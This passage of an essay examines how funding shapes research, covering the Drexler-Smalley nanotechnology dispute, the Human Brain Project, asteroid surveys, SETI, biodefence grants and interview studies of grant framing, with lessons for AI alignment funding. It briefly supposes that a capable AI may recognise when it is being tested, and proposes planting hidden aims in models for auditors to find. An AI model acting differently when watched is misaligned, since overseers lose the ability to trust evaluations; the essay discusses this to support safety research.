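Warnings about nanotechnology were less welcome than the vision of what it could do. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote in Wired that self-replicating machines might be too dangerous to develop. In September 2001 Smalley argued in Scientific American that assemblers were impossible. Drexler's organisation, the Foresight Institute, says Smalley did this because he feared for the initiative's funding. The institute is hardly a neutral source, and Smalley's chemical arguments deserve an answer whatever his motive.

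He said that to control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to control all the atoms around the reaction site as well as the one it was adding. It would need many "fingers", which would be too fat to fit because they would themselves be made of atoms. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

Drexler replied in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, an exchange introduced by the journalist Rudy Baum (2003) and published in Chemical & Engineering News on 1 December 2003. He said he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that living cells build proteins precisely without them, and that a machine could likewise bring two reactive molecules together in the right position to react by ordinary chemistry. Smalley answered that the cell's machinery works in water, which limits what it can make, and that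 Drexler had not explained what chemistry would replace it. He ended by accusing Drexler and his followers of frightening children.

Kaplan and Radin (2011) argue in *Bounding an emerging technology* that the exchange was partly about whose research counted as nanotechnology and who could speak for the field, which affected funding and legislation. They also argue that the magazines that published it helped turn a set of uncertain questions into a choice between two camps. The dispute damaged Drexler's side, but the budget doesn't suggest that it hurt the whole field, though Stix and Maas cite it as one that did. Two days after the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years.

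Even the wording of that law went against him. The House of Representatives had asked for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final text replaced molecular manufacturing with "molecular self-assembly", a process chemists already knew worked, in which molecules arrange themselves as they do in a soap film.

### Was molecular manufacturing excluded on merit?

Scientists could reasonably say they left Drexler out because his proposal was weak. He had detailed calculations but no experiments, and no laboratory knew how to take the first step towards an assembler. A reviewer with a limited budget would have had good reason to prefer a chemist who could make something that year. Some critics still regard the whole programme as premature speculation, and nobody has built the kind of assembler he described.

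The National Research Council considered the question in *A Matter of Size*, its 2006 review of the initiative. The council did not adopt Smalley's view that assemblers were impossible. It found that people could calculate the performance of such manufacturing systems in theory, but could not reliably predict the speeds, error rates or range of products they would achieve. It recommended funding researchers who could test the models experimentally.

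Given that finding, reviewers were right not to give molecular manufacturing most of the money, but they had less reason to give it almost none. A few relevant experiments did receive public funding. In Britain, a research council funded the physicist Philip Moriarty, who had publicly doubted Drexler's ideas, to test whether a microscope tip could build diamond structures atom by atom. An American agency could have funded similar experiments without believing that assemblers would work.

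The initiative probably cost Drexler's programme little money directly, since governments had hardly been funding it before. By the definitions used here, the label was almost completely diluted, but the research may have lost little of the funding it would otherwise have had. Other losses are harder to measure. A student interested in assemblers in 2005 would have found that the field's best-known chemist had called them a fantasy, and that "nanotechnology" on a job advertisement meant something else. Research on the dangers was also neglected, because the initiative had no reason to study the misuse of machines that its spokesman said could never exist.

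### A human brain in a computer

The neuroscientist Henry Markram was already running a brain simulation project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne when the European Commission began looking for "flagships", very large research programmes meant to turn European science into industrial advantage. In 2013 the Commission chose his Human Brain Project as one of the first two and promised it €1 billion. The project was meant to produce better treatments for brain disease and new kinds of computer, as well as knowledge of the brain. Markram also told funders that two billion people suffered from mental disorders and that the drugs for them weren't good enough, according to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*.

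Markram had said that the project could simulate a human brain, down to its cells, within ten years. The original grant proposal was more careful. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) quotes its aim as building a shared computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain", which sets no deadline. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist from outside the project, said in Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* that it isn't clear the project would have got funded "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal".

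Markram and two colleagues formed the executive committee, which in 2014 cut much of the project's cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, and 18 laboratories left. In July more than 150 scientists sent the Commission an open letter criticising the project's management and direction, and the number of signatures soon passed 800. Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* reported that signatories thought the committee was turning a project about the brain into one about computers. Many pledged to refuse the project's money. Markram thought some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

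A mediation committee of 27 scientists reviewed the complaints and, with two dissenters, agreed with the critics on almost every point, according to Scientific American in 2015. In its report that March, the committee objected to the concentration of power in a few leaders, especially Markram, and asked them to break the simulation into smaller, better-defined goals, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015). It also wanted cognitive neuroscience restored and part of the budget opened to outsiders. On 26 February, before the report was published, the board of directors voted to disband the executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015). A 22-member board replaced the executive committee.

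### From a simulation to an infrastructure

The new leaders emphasized tools most. *The Human Brain Project*, a Neuron article by Amunts, Ebell and colleagues, presented the project as a European research infrastructure. Its six computing platforms gradually merged into EBRAINS, an online collection of brain data, models and software that any neuroscientist can use. Other groups mapped about 200 brain structures in three dimensions. One team built models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons find where epileptic seizures begin, and recruited 356 people for a trial.

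The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without a simulated human brain. It had received €607 million, of which €406 million came from the European Union. Yves Frégnac, a cognitive scientist who took part, told Scientific American, "I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, who left after signing the open letter, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and didn't think there had been one.

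The Commission asked Pipa and colleagues to assess the project, and they were much more positive. They describe its specific objective as developing the infrastructure, and by that standard it did well. It exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, and EBRAINS had about 8,500 returning users by the end. They also accept that nobody yet fully understands the human brain.

The infrastructure goal came from the original proposal, not from the panel. When the Human Brain Project announced in 2023 that it had delivered, it could quote a 2012 summary of its aims, which described laying technical foundations for a new kind of brain research. But judging the project by its infrastructure leaves out the promise that had made it famous. As with Whirlwind, a project that starts with several aims can later be judged by whichever one it achieved. User counts are also a better measure of demand for a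 tool than of whether it has helped anyone understand the brain.

The tools narrowly survived after their funder lost its original enthusiasm. In March 2023 the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running. It then reopened the competition and awarded the money in January 2024 for work until 2026.

### Who controlled the name

In all three cases, who had made the name attractive was a poor predictor of who would later control it. Drexler's strongest claim to the word "nanotechnology" was that he had popularized it, but he had no formal position in the National Nanotechnology Initiative and no vote on its grants. Agency officials wrote the definition and scientists applied for grants under it, and neither group needed his cooperation.

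Markram began with far more power, since he had both the budget and the name, but he lost both. The neuroscientists he had excluded could refuse to take part, which Drexler could not do. A boycott of a European brain project by hundreds of European neuroscientists would have embarrassed the Commission. The project's name also supported their case, because most people would expect a "Human Brain Project" to include the study of thought.

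At the National Cancer Institute, officials controlled the programme's name, its contracts and much of the reviewing until critics persuaded the advisory board to adopt Zinder's recommendations. The critics succeeded because the board had formal authority over policy and listened to scientists like them. The reform helped open the programme to molecular biologists, who did excellent work with it. It gave no similar voice to people who cared mainly about preventing cancer, such as Blumberg, and a review group full of first-rate molecular biologists was unlikely to notice their absence.

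Peer control therefore protects a field's standards better than it protects the promise that won its funding. Neuroscientists rescued cognitive neuroscience, and chemists kept out a proposal that most of them thought unsound. If alignment researchers want a programme to keep supporting work on loss of control, its reviewers will have to be good computer scientists, some of them will also have to think the question is worth answering, and the programme's rules will have to let them act on that view.

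## Research on rare events: asteroids, extraterrestrial signals and bioterrorism

Cancer was already killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year when Congress funded the search for a cancer virus. Public money is harder to get for research on something that has never happened in recorded history and may never happen. Alignment researchers face this difficulty, as did astronomers who wanted to look for dangerous asteroids or signals from other civilisations. Biologists worried about bioterrorism faced it too, until somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators in autumn 2001, killing five people.

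### Asteroids

In about 1990 Congress asked NASA how to find asteroids that might hit the Earth and how to deflect or destroy them. The astronomers who studied detection described the danger plainly in NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992). They conceded that the chance of a large impact in any one year was extremely small, but argued that the consequences would be catastrophic enough to justify a search. They even took the name "Spaceguard" from a science-fiction novel by Arthur C. Clarke.

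The greatest risk came from objects more than a kilometre across. A survey telescope photographs the same patch of sky several times in a night, which reveals asteroids because they move relative to the stars. Further measurements give their orbits. The astronomers proposed an international network of such telescopes, which NASA expected to raise discoveries from a few a month to as many as a thousand. A nearly complete census would then take about 25 years instead of several centuries. An asteroid on a dangerous orbit would typically pass the Earth hundreds of times before hitting it, so there would probably be decades of warning, though a new comet would give much less.

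Officials can calculate how much a survey like this reduces risk. Suppose a large asteroid hits the Earth once every 500,000 years on average. If astronomers find 90% of the large asteroids and none is heading for the Earth, the remaining risk comes from the undiscovered 10%, so the annual risk falls from 1 in 500,000 to about 1 in 5 million. Astronomers can also estimate how many they have missed. If nine out of ten large asteroids in new images are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is roughly 90% complete.

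Even so, funding came slowly. David Morrison presented the study's conclusions to a congressional committee in 1993. In *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2002), he told the same committee that there had been very little recognition or support outside the committee at the time. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth. NASA committed in 1998 to finding 90% of near-Earth objects larger than a kilometre within ten years, and reached that goal a few years late.

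Asteroid researchers also gave near-term reasons for their work. Participants in the workshop *The Collision of an Asteroid or Comet with the Earth* (1993) warned that a military power might mistake a small asteroid exploding in the atmosphere for a nuclear attack. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory adapted Air Force satellite-tracking technology and became the leading discoverer of near-Earth asteroids around 2000. The security argument gave researchers another reason to search for asteroids without changing what they searched for.

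By 2003 the survey was going well enough for NASA to ask a team of scientists what to do about smaller objects, which are far more numerous and can still devastate a region. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those over 140 metres by the end of 2020. Neither Congress nor the White House provided the extra money, and NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin. By 2026 astronomers had found nearly all the objects over a kilometre but only about half of those over 140 metres. They were, however, discovering roughly 3,000 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes a year, up from about 200 in 1998.

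For most of the 2000s, NASA spent only about $4 million a year on the search for asteroids. The budget reached about $40 million in 2014 and $150 million by 2019, when it included a deflection test. The growth began after President Obama named an asteroid as a destination for astronauts, and it continued after an object about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured more than a thousand people. It is hard to say how much of the money came from fear of catastrophe and how much from interest in exploration.

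In the deflection test, called the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos in September 2022. Dimorphos is an asteroid about 160 metres across that orbits a larger one. The test needed to change its orbital period by at least 73 seconds to succeed, and the collision shortened it by about 32 minutes. Engineers had tested a defence against a rare catastrophe on a harmless object of a realistic size. Alignment researchers have less reason to assume that results from present systems will carry over to more capable ones, because a larger asteroid obeys the same mechanics as a small one, whereas a more capable AI may recognise that it is being tested.

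### Extraterrestrial signals

In 1975, NASA began funding studies for a search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). The search was meant to look for radio signals confined to a very narrow band of frequencies, which a transmitter can produce but known natural sources do not. Engineers built receivers that divided the radio spectrum into millions of channels and checked them all at once.

Nobody could say how likely the search was to succeed. The astronomer Frank Drake had written an equation for the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we might detect:

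N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

In the Drake equation, R* is the rate at which stars form, fp is the fraction with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next three terms are the fractions of such planets on which life appears, becomes intelligent and develops the means to communicate. L is how long a civilisation remains detectable. In the early 1990s scientists had good data on only one of the seven terms. Drake estimated about 10,000 civilisations, while two sceptics used the same equation to put the chance of any other intelligent life in the galaxy at 3%.

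The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that the chance of finding an extraterrestrial signal was so low that NASA could treat it as zero. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that no argument of this kind could replace a search. Sceptics and alignment researchers disagree about AI in a similar way, though a negative result would mean something different in each case. A thorough search that found no signal would still teach astronomers something about the galaxy, and nobody would be in danger if it had missed one.

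John Billingham, who ran the SETI programme, and Stephen Garber each tell its history in a chapter of NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015). In 1978 Senator William Proxmire gave the programme his "Golden Fleece" award for wasting public money, and in 1981 he had its funding for the following year removed. Carl Sagan persuaded him to drop his opposition, and the funding returned in 1983. NASA then called the work the Microwave Observing Project and spent between $1.5 million and $2.4 million a year on it for the rest of the decade.

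The budget for NASA's search for extraterrestrials rose from $4.2 million in 1990 to $11.5 million in 1991, and ridicule increased too. One congressman said that anyone could read about aliens in a supermarket tabloid for 75 cents. In *NASA Search for Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future*, Veggeberg reports that congressional staff blamed the "giggle factor", because legislators could easily get into print by mocking the search.

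In 1992 the project became the High Resolution Microwave Survey. Billingham writes that Congress ordered the new name, while Garber describes it as part of NASA's response to political pressure. NASA also moved the project from its life sciences division to its solar system exploration division, and placed it in a programme for finding other planets.

The new name concealed very little, since the managers titled their own account *Searching for Intelligent Life in the Universe* and put the official name in the subtitle. They began observing on 12 October 1992, the 500th anniversary of Columbus's arrival in America, and invited the press to hear speeches about a new age of discovery.

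### The Senate vote and its aftermath

In September 1993 Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada proposed an amendment to end the programme. He argued that the government had to reduce its deficit and that the same money would build 150 houses in Nevada. Three senators spoke strongly for keeping the programme, but the amendment passed 77 to 23. According to AIP's *Senate Action on SSC, NSF, NASA* (1993), the amendment cut $12.3 million from an $87 billion bill, about one dollar in every 7,000. In a press release that Scoles quotes in *Feds Reluctant to Fund ET Search, Says 'Contact' Scientist in New Book*, Bryan announced the end of "the Great Martian Chase". The final bill left $1 million, which AIP reported was only for closing the programme down.

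The total cost since 1975 was $56.9 million by Garber's figures and just under $78 million according to Billingham. More than half of the difference comes from 1990 to 1992, for which Billingham reports higher annual budgets.

That same week, the Senate voted to keep the space station, at nearly $2 billion for the year. Garber thinks SETI was vulnerable partly because it was cheap. The team built much of its own equipment, so no large contractor had jobs to defend. NASA had just fought for its bigger projects and had little influence left. Biologists and astronomers each regarded SETI as outside their own field. Bryan also refused to meet the scientists, so they could not try to persuade him as Sagan had persuaded Proxmire.

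The name probably mattered less than any of this. NASA adopted it because the programme was already in trouble, so the cancellation a year later isn't evidence that neutral names do harm. But it shows that a neutral name gives little protection when opponents know what the project is for and can describe it more vividly than its managers.

Presenting the search for extraterrestrial signals as having practical uses too might have helped it more. The Federal Aviation Administration was interested in the frequency analysers for air traffic control, and the National Security Agency wanted to learn about techniques for eavesdropping and code-breaking. But either agency could have paid for a better receiver without supporting the search.

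Wealthy people from the computer industry, including William Hewlett, David Packard and Gordon Moore, saved part of the search by helping the non-profit SETI Institute raise $7.5 million to continue it until June 1995. NASA lent the equipment. The revived search, called Project Phoenix, had examined about 800 nearby stars by 2004. The donors did not replace the other half of NASA's programme, a survey of the whole sky, though other groups later ran their own surveys.

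Private money could also run short. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, gave $25 million towards a planned array of 350 radio dishes, and the institute raised another $25 million. Together, the two sums paid for 42 dishes. The array closed in April 2011 after the National Science Foundation and the state of California cut their support. It reopened in December with $200,000 in donations from the public and work for the Air Force.

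Government support went instead to astrobiology, the study of life in the universe. NASA set up an astrobiology programme in 1996, which grew to include an institute of more than 700 scientists. *NASA Inspector General Audit of the SETI Institute* (2019) records that the SETI Institute widened its work to astrobiology, climate science and planetary exploration. This kept the organisation in business, but most of the grants did not fund listening for signals. NASA did not lend its name to a workshop on "technosignatures", or signs of technology on other worlds, until 2018, after what Nielsen (2019), in *SETI's Charismatic Megafauna*, calls a de facto ban of more than twenty years.

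### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

Microbiologists had the opposite problem after 2001, when the government offered them far more money than they had asked for. Most of the research money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIAID's budget for biodefence (protection against biological attack) rose from $42 million in 2001 to about $1.6 billion in 2004.

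In March 2005 more than 750 microbiologists published an open letter in Science to the director of NIH, concluding that the agency was diverting money from important public health research. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, had compared grants awarded from 1996 to 2000 with those awarded from 2001 to January 2005. Grants mentioning the organisms that officials considered likely weapons rose from 33 to 497. Grants for bacteria that scientists use as simple models of how microbes work fell 41%, from 490 to 289, and grants for other disease-causing microbes fell 27%, from 627 to 457. Miller reports in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that another 77 scientists, all at NIH, soon joined the criticism.

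NIAID replied within two weeks in *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). Its officials said that the $1.5 billion was new money, which the government would otherwise have given to the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security. They published their own figures:

| | 2000 | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefence budget | $33 million | $1,162 million | $1,658 million |
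| Other NIAID budget | $1,744 million | $2,445 million | $2,646 million |
| Biodefence project grants | 82 | 491 | 887 (estimate) |
| Other project grants | 3,168 | 3,478 | 3,280 (estimate) |

The officials also criticised Ebright's method. He had compared periods of unequal length, one of five years and the other of four years and four months. He had counted grants from four review panels, although by 2004 NIAID was funding work on bacterial physiology that had come through 30 panels. He had also searched for words in project summaries, but more summaries mention a term such as "plague" than describe projects studying the plague bacterium.

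The difference in length explains only part of the fall. Grants per year fell by about 32% for model bacteria and about 16% for other disease-causing microbes. The missing panels are a more serious objection, because some of the grants may have gone through a different panel.

NIAID's figures are good evidence that biodefence did not take money from its ordinary budget as a whole. That budget grew by 52% between 2000 and 2005, while the rest of NIH, outside biodefence, grew by 50%. If officials had diverted money from NIAID's ordinary budget, it should have grown more slowly than the rest of NIH. The number of ordinary grants did fall after 2003, which NIAID blamed on rising costs and a flat budget.

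But totals don't show what happened to each speciality. NIAID showed that grants in bacterial physiology had increased, but its count included biodefence grants in that field. It published no separate count for model bacteria, so its figures don't rule out the loss that worried Ebright most. Officials did not deny that researchers were moving into biodefence, but replied that scientists always move when a new field opens.

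Some researchers gained because NIAID defined biodefence broadly. Its list included more than 50 organisms, among them influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis and common causes of food poisoning. Money for salmonella research rose by 270% between 2000 and 2004, and much of the increase in such work came from biodefence funds. NIAID also relabelled existing studies of anthrax and plague as biodefence and moved them to the new budget, which freed general money for research on other microbes and so helped people who had never applied for biodefence grants.

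An alignment researcher offered security money should therefore ask whether the money is new and how it will affect her own speciality. The comparison with NIAID is too optimistic in one respect. Microbiologists had a separate budget of nearly $2 billion when the biodefence money arrived, so those who did not want biodefence money could usually apply elsewhere. Governments have built no comparable base of funding for alignment research.

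### Preparing for all hazards

The government also gave state and local health departments money to prepare for an attack. Many took an "all-hazards" approach, using the money to prepare for epidemics, floods and accidents as well. A laboratory that can identify anthrax can also identify other bacteria, and staff who can trace the victims of an attack can also trace a measles outbreak.

The Milbank Memorial Fund (2016) treated Texas as a case study in the "mixed blessings" of bioterrorism money. San Antonio expanded its laboratories and trained its nurses to do more than one job, so that a prenatal care nurse could also respond to a radioactive bomb. But the city's health director said that preparing for terrorism had temporarily displaced some of the department's other work.

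George Avery of Purdue University studied the money's effects across local health departments. According to Neubert's (2010) report for the university, he found that it did not appear to have improved local public health resources in general, but had increased capacity for epidemiology, the work of detecting and tracking disease. Departments need epidemiology in both an attack and an ordinary outbreak. The money therefore built capacity where the two tasks overlapped and did little elsewhere, which is consistent with Baum's argument about co-benefits.

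Health departments also met some requirements more readily than others. GAO's *HHS Bioterrorism Preparedness Programs*, a review by Congress's auditors, found that every state had made progress but none had met all the requirements for 2002. Most had set up an advisory committee and connected 90% of their population to an alert network. Both steps are useful and easy to check, but a state can have a committee and still handle an epidemic badly.

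The Institute of Medicine (2014) later reported that preparedness funding had "dwindled considerably since 2008". Congress provided extra money during emergencies such as the 2009 influenza pandemic, but Domestic Preparedness pointed out that almost all health departments depend on regular federal funding to pay permanent staff. A single grant can pay for laboratory equipment, but not for keeping an experienced epidemiologist. When covid-19 arrived in 2020, local health departments had fewer employees than in 2008.

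Alignment research also depends on skilled people, so a large security grant that ends after three years could leave the field with computers and test software but few people who know which experiments to run next.

### When researchers can name the catastrophe

Asteroid researchers could be open about their subject because they had an unusually good case. Craters on the Earth and the Moon show roughly how often impacts happen, and the public had seen one on Jupiter. Astronomers could promise to find a stated share of the asteroids by a stated date, and legislators could check whether they had. SETI had no precedent and no agreed probability of success, although its managers could count the stars they had searched. Biodefence researchers could point to a recent attack, but experts disagreed widely about how likely a much larger one was.

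These advantages made openness easier but didn't bring in much money. In the early 2000s NASA spent about a third as much each year on finding asteroids as it had spent on SETI in 1992. NIAID was soon spending about 400 times as much on biodefence as NASA spent on finding asteroids, although nobody could calculate the probability of a bioterrorist attack. A few letters containing anthrax had increased funding more than any estimate of risk had.

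Asteroid researchers were also fortunate that nobody makes money from asteroid impacts, so an official could admit the danger without criticising an industry or another part of the government. AI companies, and agencies that want to use more AI, have reasons to dislike a programme whose title describes AI as a possible cause of human extinction.

Experts disagree about the probability of losing control of AI, and the precedents so far are minor. Nobody can list all the ways a future system might fail, so nobody can report that researchers have dealt with 90% of them. But a funder could set a narrower target. If one team deliberately trained hidden aims into a set of models, the funder could require another team to find 90% of those aims. The result would be weaker evidence about aims that arose by accident than an asteroid catalogue is about asteroids, but legislators could check it, and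 the researchers would not have to hide what they were looking for.

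## What scientists say they do to win grants

Astronomers who search for asteroids can state their real subject on the first page of a proposal, but scientists in many other fields think they cannot. Archives seldom show what those scientists do instead, because the files contain only the finished proposals. Sociologists have asked scientists, mostly in physics and medicine, about their discussions of what to leave out.

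### Four ways to respond to a funder

The sociologist Grit Laudel compared experimental physicists at German and Australian universities in *The Art of Getting Funded* (2006). As their universities' own research money shrank, the physicists depended more on outside grants. A companion article, *The 'Quality Myth'*, reports 45 interviews in Germany and 21 in Australia. The physicists' strategies differed between the two countries because funding conditions did, and top scientists behaved differently from the rest. Laudel concluded that adapting to funders affected the research, including its quality and how innovative it was. She expected the same in other fields that need expensive resources and have moved from steady university money to grants. This would apply to alignment researchers who train large models, though perhaps not to those who work on mathematical theory.

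Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, sorted such responses into four groups. For our alignment researcher, they might look like this:

- Changing the resource environment. She moves to a university with its own research money, or persuades an agency to mention deception in its next solicitation. This is neither relabelling nor goal drift, since she is changing her funder or her funder's mind.
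- Acquiring resources. She applies to more funders and describes her deception test as a security test. This is relabelling, as long as the test stays the same.
- Using resources differently. She runs the deception experiment on computers that a reliability grant paid for. This protects her aim, although the agency may regard it as moral hazard.
- Adapting the content of the research. She gives up on deception and studies how planning software copes with missing data, which is goal drift. If she only tests a smaller model because she can't afford a large one, she has kept her aim but will get a less useful answer.

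Laudel notes that all four affect the research. Relabelling, for example, can make the research drift, because an applicant who promises a security test has to spend time delivering one.

Gläser and Laudel (2016), in *Governing Science*, reviewed earlier studies and found plenty of "window dressing", in which scientists made their proposals look like what the funder wanted. But they also found that scientists changed their research, moving towards mainstream, low-risk and applied topics, partly because reviewers chose such work and partly because applicants expected them to. Grants could also keep people from changing subject, since reviewers preferred applicants with experience of the topic. Scientists who wanted to start something new had to "bootleg" it, using money from an existing grant.

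In a 1996 comparison that Gläser and Laudel cite, the better-funded scientists adapted more to government priorities. When the Dutch and Canadian governments set up programmes for priority areas, Dutch scientists had other funding, so they could afford to spend the new money on expanding their work in those areas. Canadian scientists were short of funding and used the money to keep their existing research going. By 2014 the Dutch system had lost its spare money too, and a later study found that government priorities could now make other fields disappear.

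Relabelling also becomes harder when a funder or regulator checks the claim. French law allowed research on human embryonic stem cells only if it was likely to lead to significant advances in treatment. Scientists had to provide evidence of this, and their work shifted from basic questions towards particular diseases. American scientists faced limits on federal funding for this research, but those at elite universities could use other money, and the field recovered within a few years.

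### Two groups in Copenhagen

Kladakis, Aagaard and Hansen (2022), in *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain*, interviewed ten biomedical scientists at the University of Copenhagen in autumn 2016. Five worked in an ordinary department and relied on small grants. The other five worked in two research centres with ten-year grants from a foundation linked to a large pharmaceutical company.

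Both groups said they had to frame their work to suit funders more than they used to. The department scientists also switched topics and joined each other's projects to find something fundable. Some did more teaching instead, which kept them employed but left less time for research. Four of the five said they could not do the research they ideally wanted to do, and one wrote ideas down and put them in a drawer.

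All five centre scientists said they could largely follow their own interests, but some described choosing safer projects or moving towards treatments that companies could sell. One explained that this happens without anyone changing a proposal, because a group with ten possible projects submits the ones most likely to suit the call. It does this even if it would rather do another project that is too basic and has nothing to do with cancer or the brain. The proposals are honest and the group wants to do the experiments, but the funder's interests have influenced which ones it chose.

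Long, generous grants therefore gave the centre scientists more freedom without removing the pressure to look productive for the next application. Kladakis and colleagues note that they could report only perceived effects, and that they were not qualified to judge whether the department scientists were struggling because of funding or because others did better research. The centre scientists acknowledged that they succeeded partly because they worked in areas that funders favoured. Five people in each group are too few to show how common any of this is, and a private foundation may behave differently from a government.

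### Giving the funder more than it asked for

Forty-one scientists in New Zealand described in interviews how they had won grants from the Health Research Council, the government's main funder of health research. They had learned to show that a project would work, that it matched the council's priorities and that the team had a good record. These requirements are reasonable, but competition was severe, and applicants sought an advantage by going further than the council required. One panel member recalled six awards for 93 applications.

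Some scientists had almost finished a study before they applied for the money to do it. Others cut the riskiest parts of their studies. One scientist's team made its basic research programme more applied after hints from the funder, some of them not very subtle. Another said the funded study was what the criteria called for, and possibly not what the team would have pursued on its own. Applicants also put senior scientists' names first when junior colleagues would do most of the work.

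The move to applied research was goal drift, but it happened before the grant began, so an auditor who compared the proposal with the published results would find that the team had done exactly what it promised. The interviews also suggest that a funder's mild preference can strongly affect what applicants propose. If officials say they would welcome some relevance to security, and only one applicant in 15 will win, few applicants will risk offering no more than that.

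### Thirty years of German proposals

In 1921 the biochemist Otto Warburg applied to the forerunner of the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), Germany's main research funder. His application reportedly consisted of one sentence, "I require 10,000 marks," and he got the full amount. Later applicants had to write more. *The Way We Ask for Money* (Serrano Velarde, 2018) examines how they wrote, using 80 successful DFG proposals, ten by organic chemists and ten by political scientists from each of the years 1975, 1985, 1995 and 2005.

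Grant applications in political science and chemistry changed most between 1985 and 1995, when applicants began to argue that their projects would succeed and to describe the results they expected. In 1985 a political scientist could still write that an open research strategy was "an absolute necessity". By 2005 political scientists were including detailed work programmes and plans for dealing with risks. In 1975 chemists treated failure as a normal part of experimenting, but by 1995 they were explaining how they would prevent it.

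The DFG had not demanded this, and its guidelines had hardly changed since 1977. Serrano Velarde's explanation is that competition increased and applicants tried to anticipate what reviewers from their own field would think. She notes that her data show the two trends moving together but do not prove that one caused the other.

The chemists' new language had little effect on their stated aims, so it looks mostly like relabelling. Throughout the 30 years they mainly wanted better ways of making molecules, although they grew more interested in what other disciplines could do with the results. Political scientists' aims did change, from describing politics to explaining it, but the cause may be a new generation's idea of good political science. The evidence in both cases covers only what successful applicants promised to do, not what they did.

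If Serrano Velarde is right, alignment researchers applying to a fund named after alignment might use their own vocabulary and still feel obliged to promise predictable results, because they would be competing for the approval of other alignment researchers. This pressure matters most for questions where nobody yet knows which experiments will work. A shift to more predictable projects under a security programme is therefore not necessarily due to the word "security".

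### Changing direction after the award

Scientists also change their plans once they have the money. For a 2025 study, which she summarises in *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers in several countries. They said that changes were common between the award of a grant and publication. Almost all mentioned lucky discoveries, and several said that these had come from failed experiments. Others had changed direction because of something a collaborator knew, or because their institution told them to, as when malaria researchers had to work on covid-19.

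Drift is usually good when it follows a failed experiment. A change that an institution orders during an emergency may also be worthwhile, but it isn't based on what the researcher has learned about malaria. Coburn's interviewees could more easily make their own changes when they had flexible grants and a tolerant funder. One compared some funders to trains, which can reach only a fixed destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore.

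One scientist in New Zealand remembered when grant winners could drop their original aims for a better question, provided they kept publishing. Now, the scientist said, the council held them to the plan. A funder of alignment research could prevent drift by holding researchers to their plans, but this would also stop a researcher from abandoning a deception test she had found to be useless. Coburn suggests that funders run an experiment comparing ordinary grants with grants that let researchers follow their results.

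### The Fast Grants survey

People who think grants distort science often cite a survey in which 78% of scientists said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. The figure comes from an essay by Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu in the online magazine Future. Cowen announced the essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (June 2021). Fast Grants was a private programme the three had started in April 2020 to fund covid-19 research.

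The survey had 81 respondents, all recipients of these grants, so the 78% represents about 63 people. 81% also said their research would become more ambitious, 62% said they would work outside their usual field, and 44% said they would pursue more hypotheses that others considered unlikely. The essay concluded that scientists themselves did not want the cautious research that modern science is accused of producing.

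The figures suggest that many able scientists feel constrained, but are weak evidence about near-term framing. The respondents had all been willing to work on an urgent practical problem, and many were at leading universities. They were answering a funder that wanted to show that faster, looser grants could work. "A lot" also covers very different changes, from dropping a disease the government favours to buying a better microscope. People also find it easier to say they would change direction than to do it. *The Elasticity of Science*, which uses actual grant data, finds that scientists need a substantial amount of money to move even to slightly different topics.

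In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a nationally representative sample of academic researchers how hypothetical grants with randomly varied features would affect their research strategies. Longer grants increased willingness to take risks only among tenured professors. This suggests that better grant terms may do little to encourage risk-taking by a junior alignment researcher who could lose her job, though a longer grant is not the same as one with fewer constraints.

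### What scientists cannot report

A scientist may adapt without noticing. Suppose our researcher starts out spending 80% of her time studying deception and cuts that share by a tenth each year. After eight years it is about 34%, though it never fell by more than eight percentage points in a year. If an interviewer asks whether her latest grant changed her work, she can honestly answer "not much". The same may have happened to the centre scientists in Copenhagen who felt free while moving towards commercial work, or they may simply have become interested in that work.

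Scientists can also exaggerate the pressure. Someone whose proposals keep failing may prefer to blame the funder's priorities, and almost anyone who depends on grants would like fewer conditions attached.

Interviews with grant winners can also overstate how many people adapt their projects, and miss the research that disappeared. All 41 New Zealand scientists had won grants, as had everyone in the Fast Grants survey. Gläser and Laudel write that very little is known about people who lose. Suppose 100 alignment researchers apply to a security agency for grants. Forty reshape their projects to suit it and 16 of them win, while four of the other 60 win. An interviewer who speaks only to the 20 winners will find that 80% reshaped their projects, twice the share among all applicants. She will also miss the 56 who kept their original projects and got nothing, some of whom may have left the subject.

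Even an accurate account of a change doesn't establish its cause. Gläser and Laudel describe a dispute over a 1989 Spanish scheme that paid academics more for publishing in international journals. Publications rose, and one group of analysts credited the scheme. Another group then found a similar rise among researchers the scheme did not cover.

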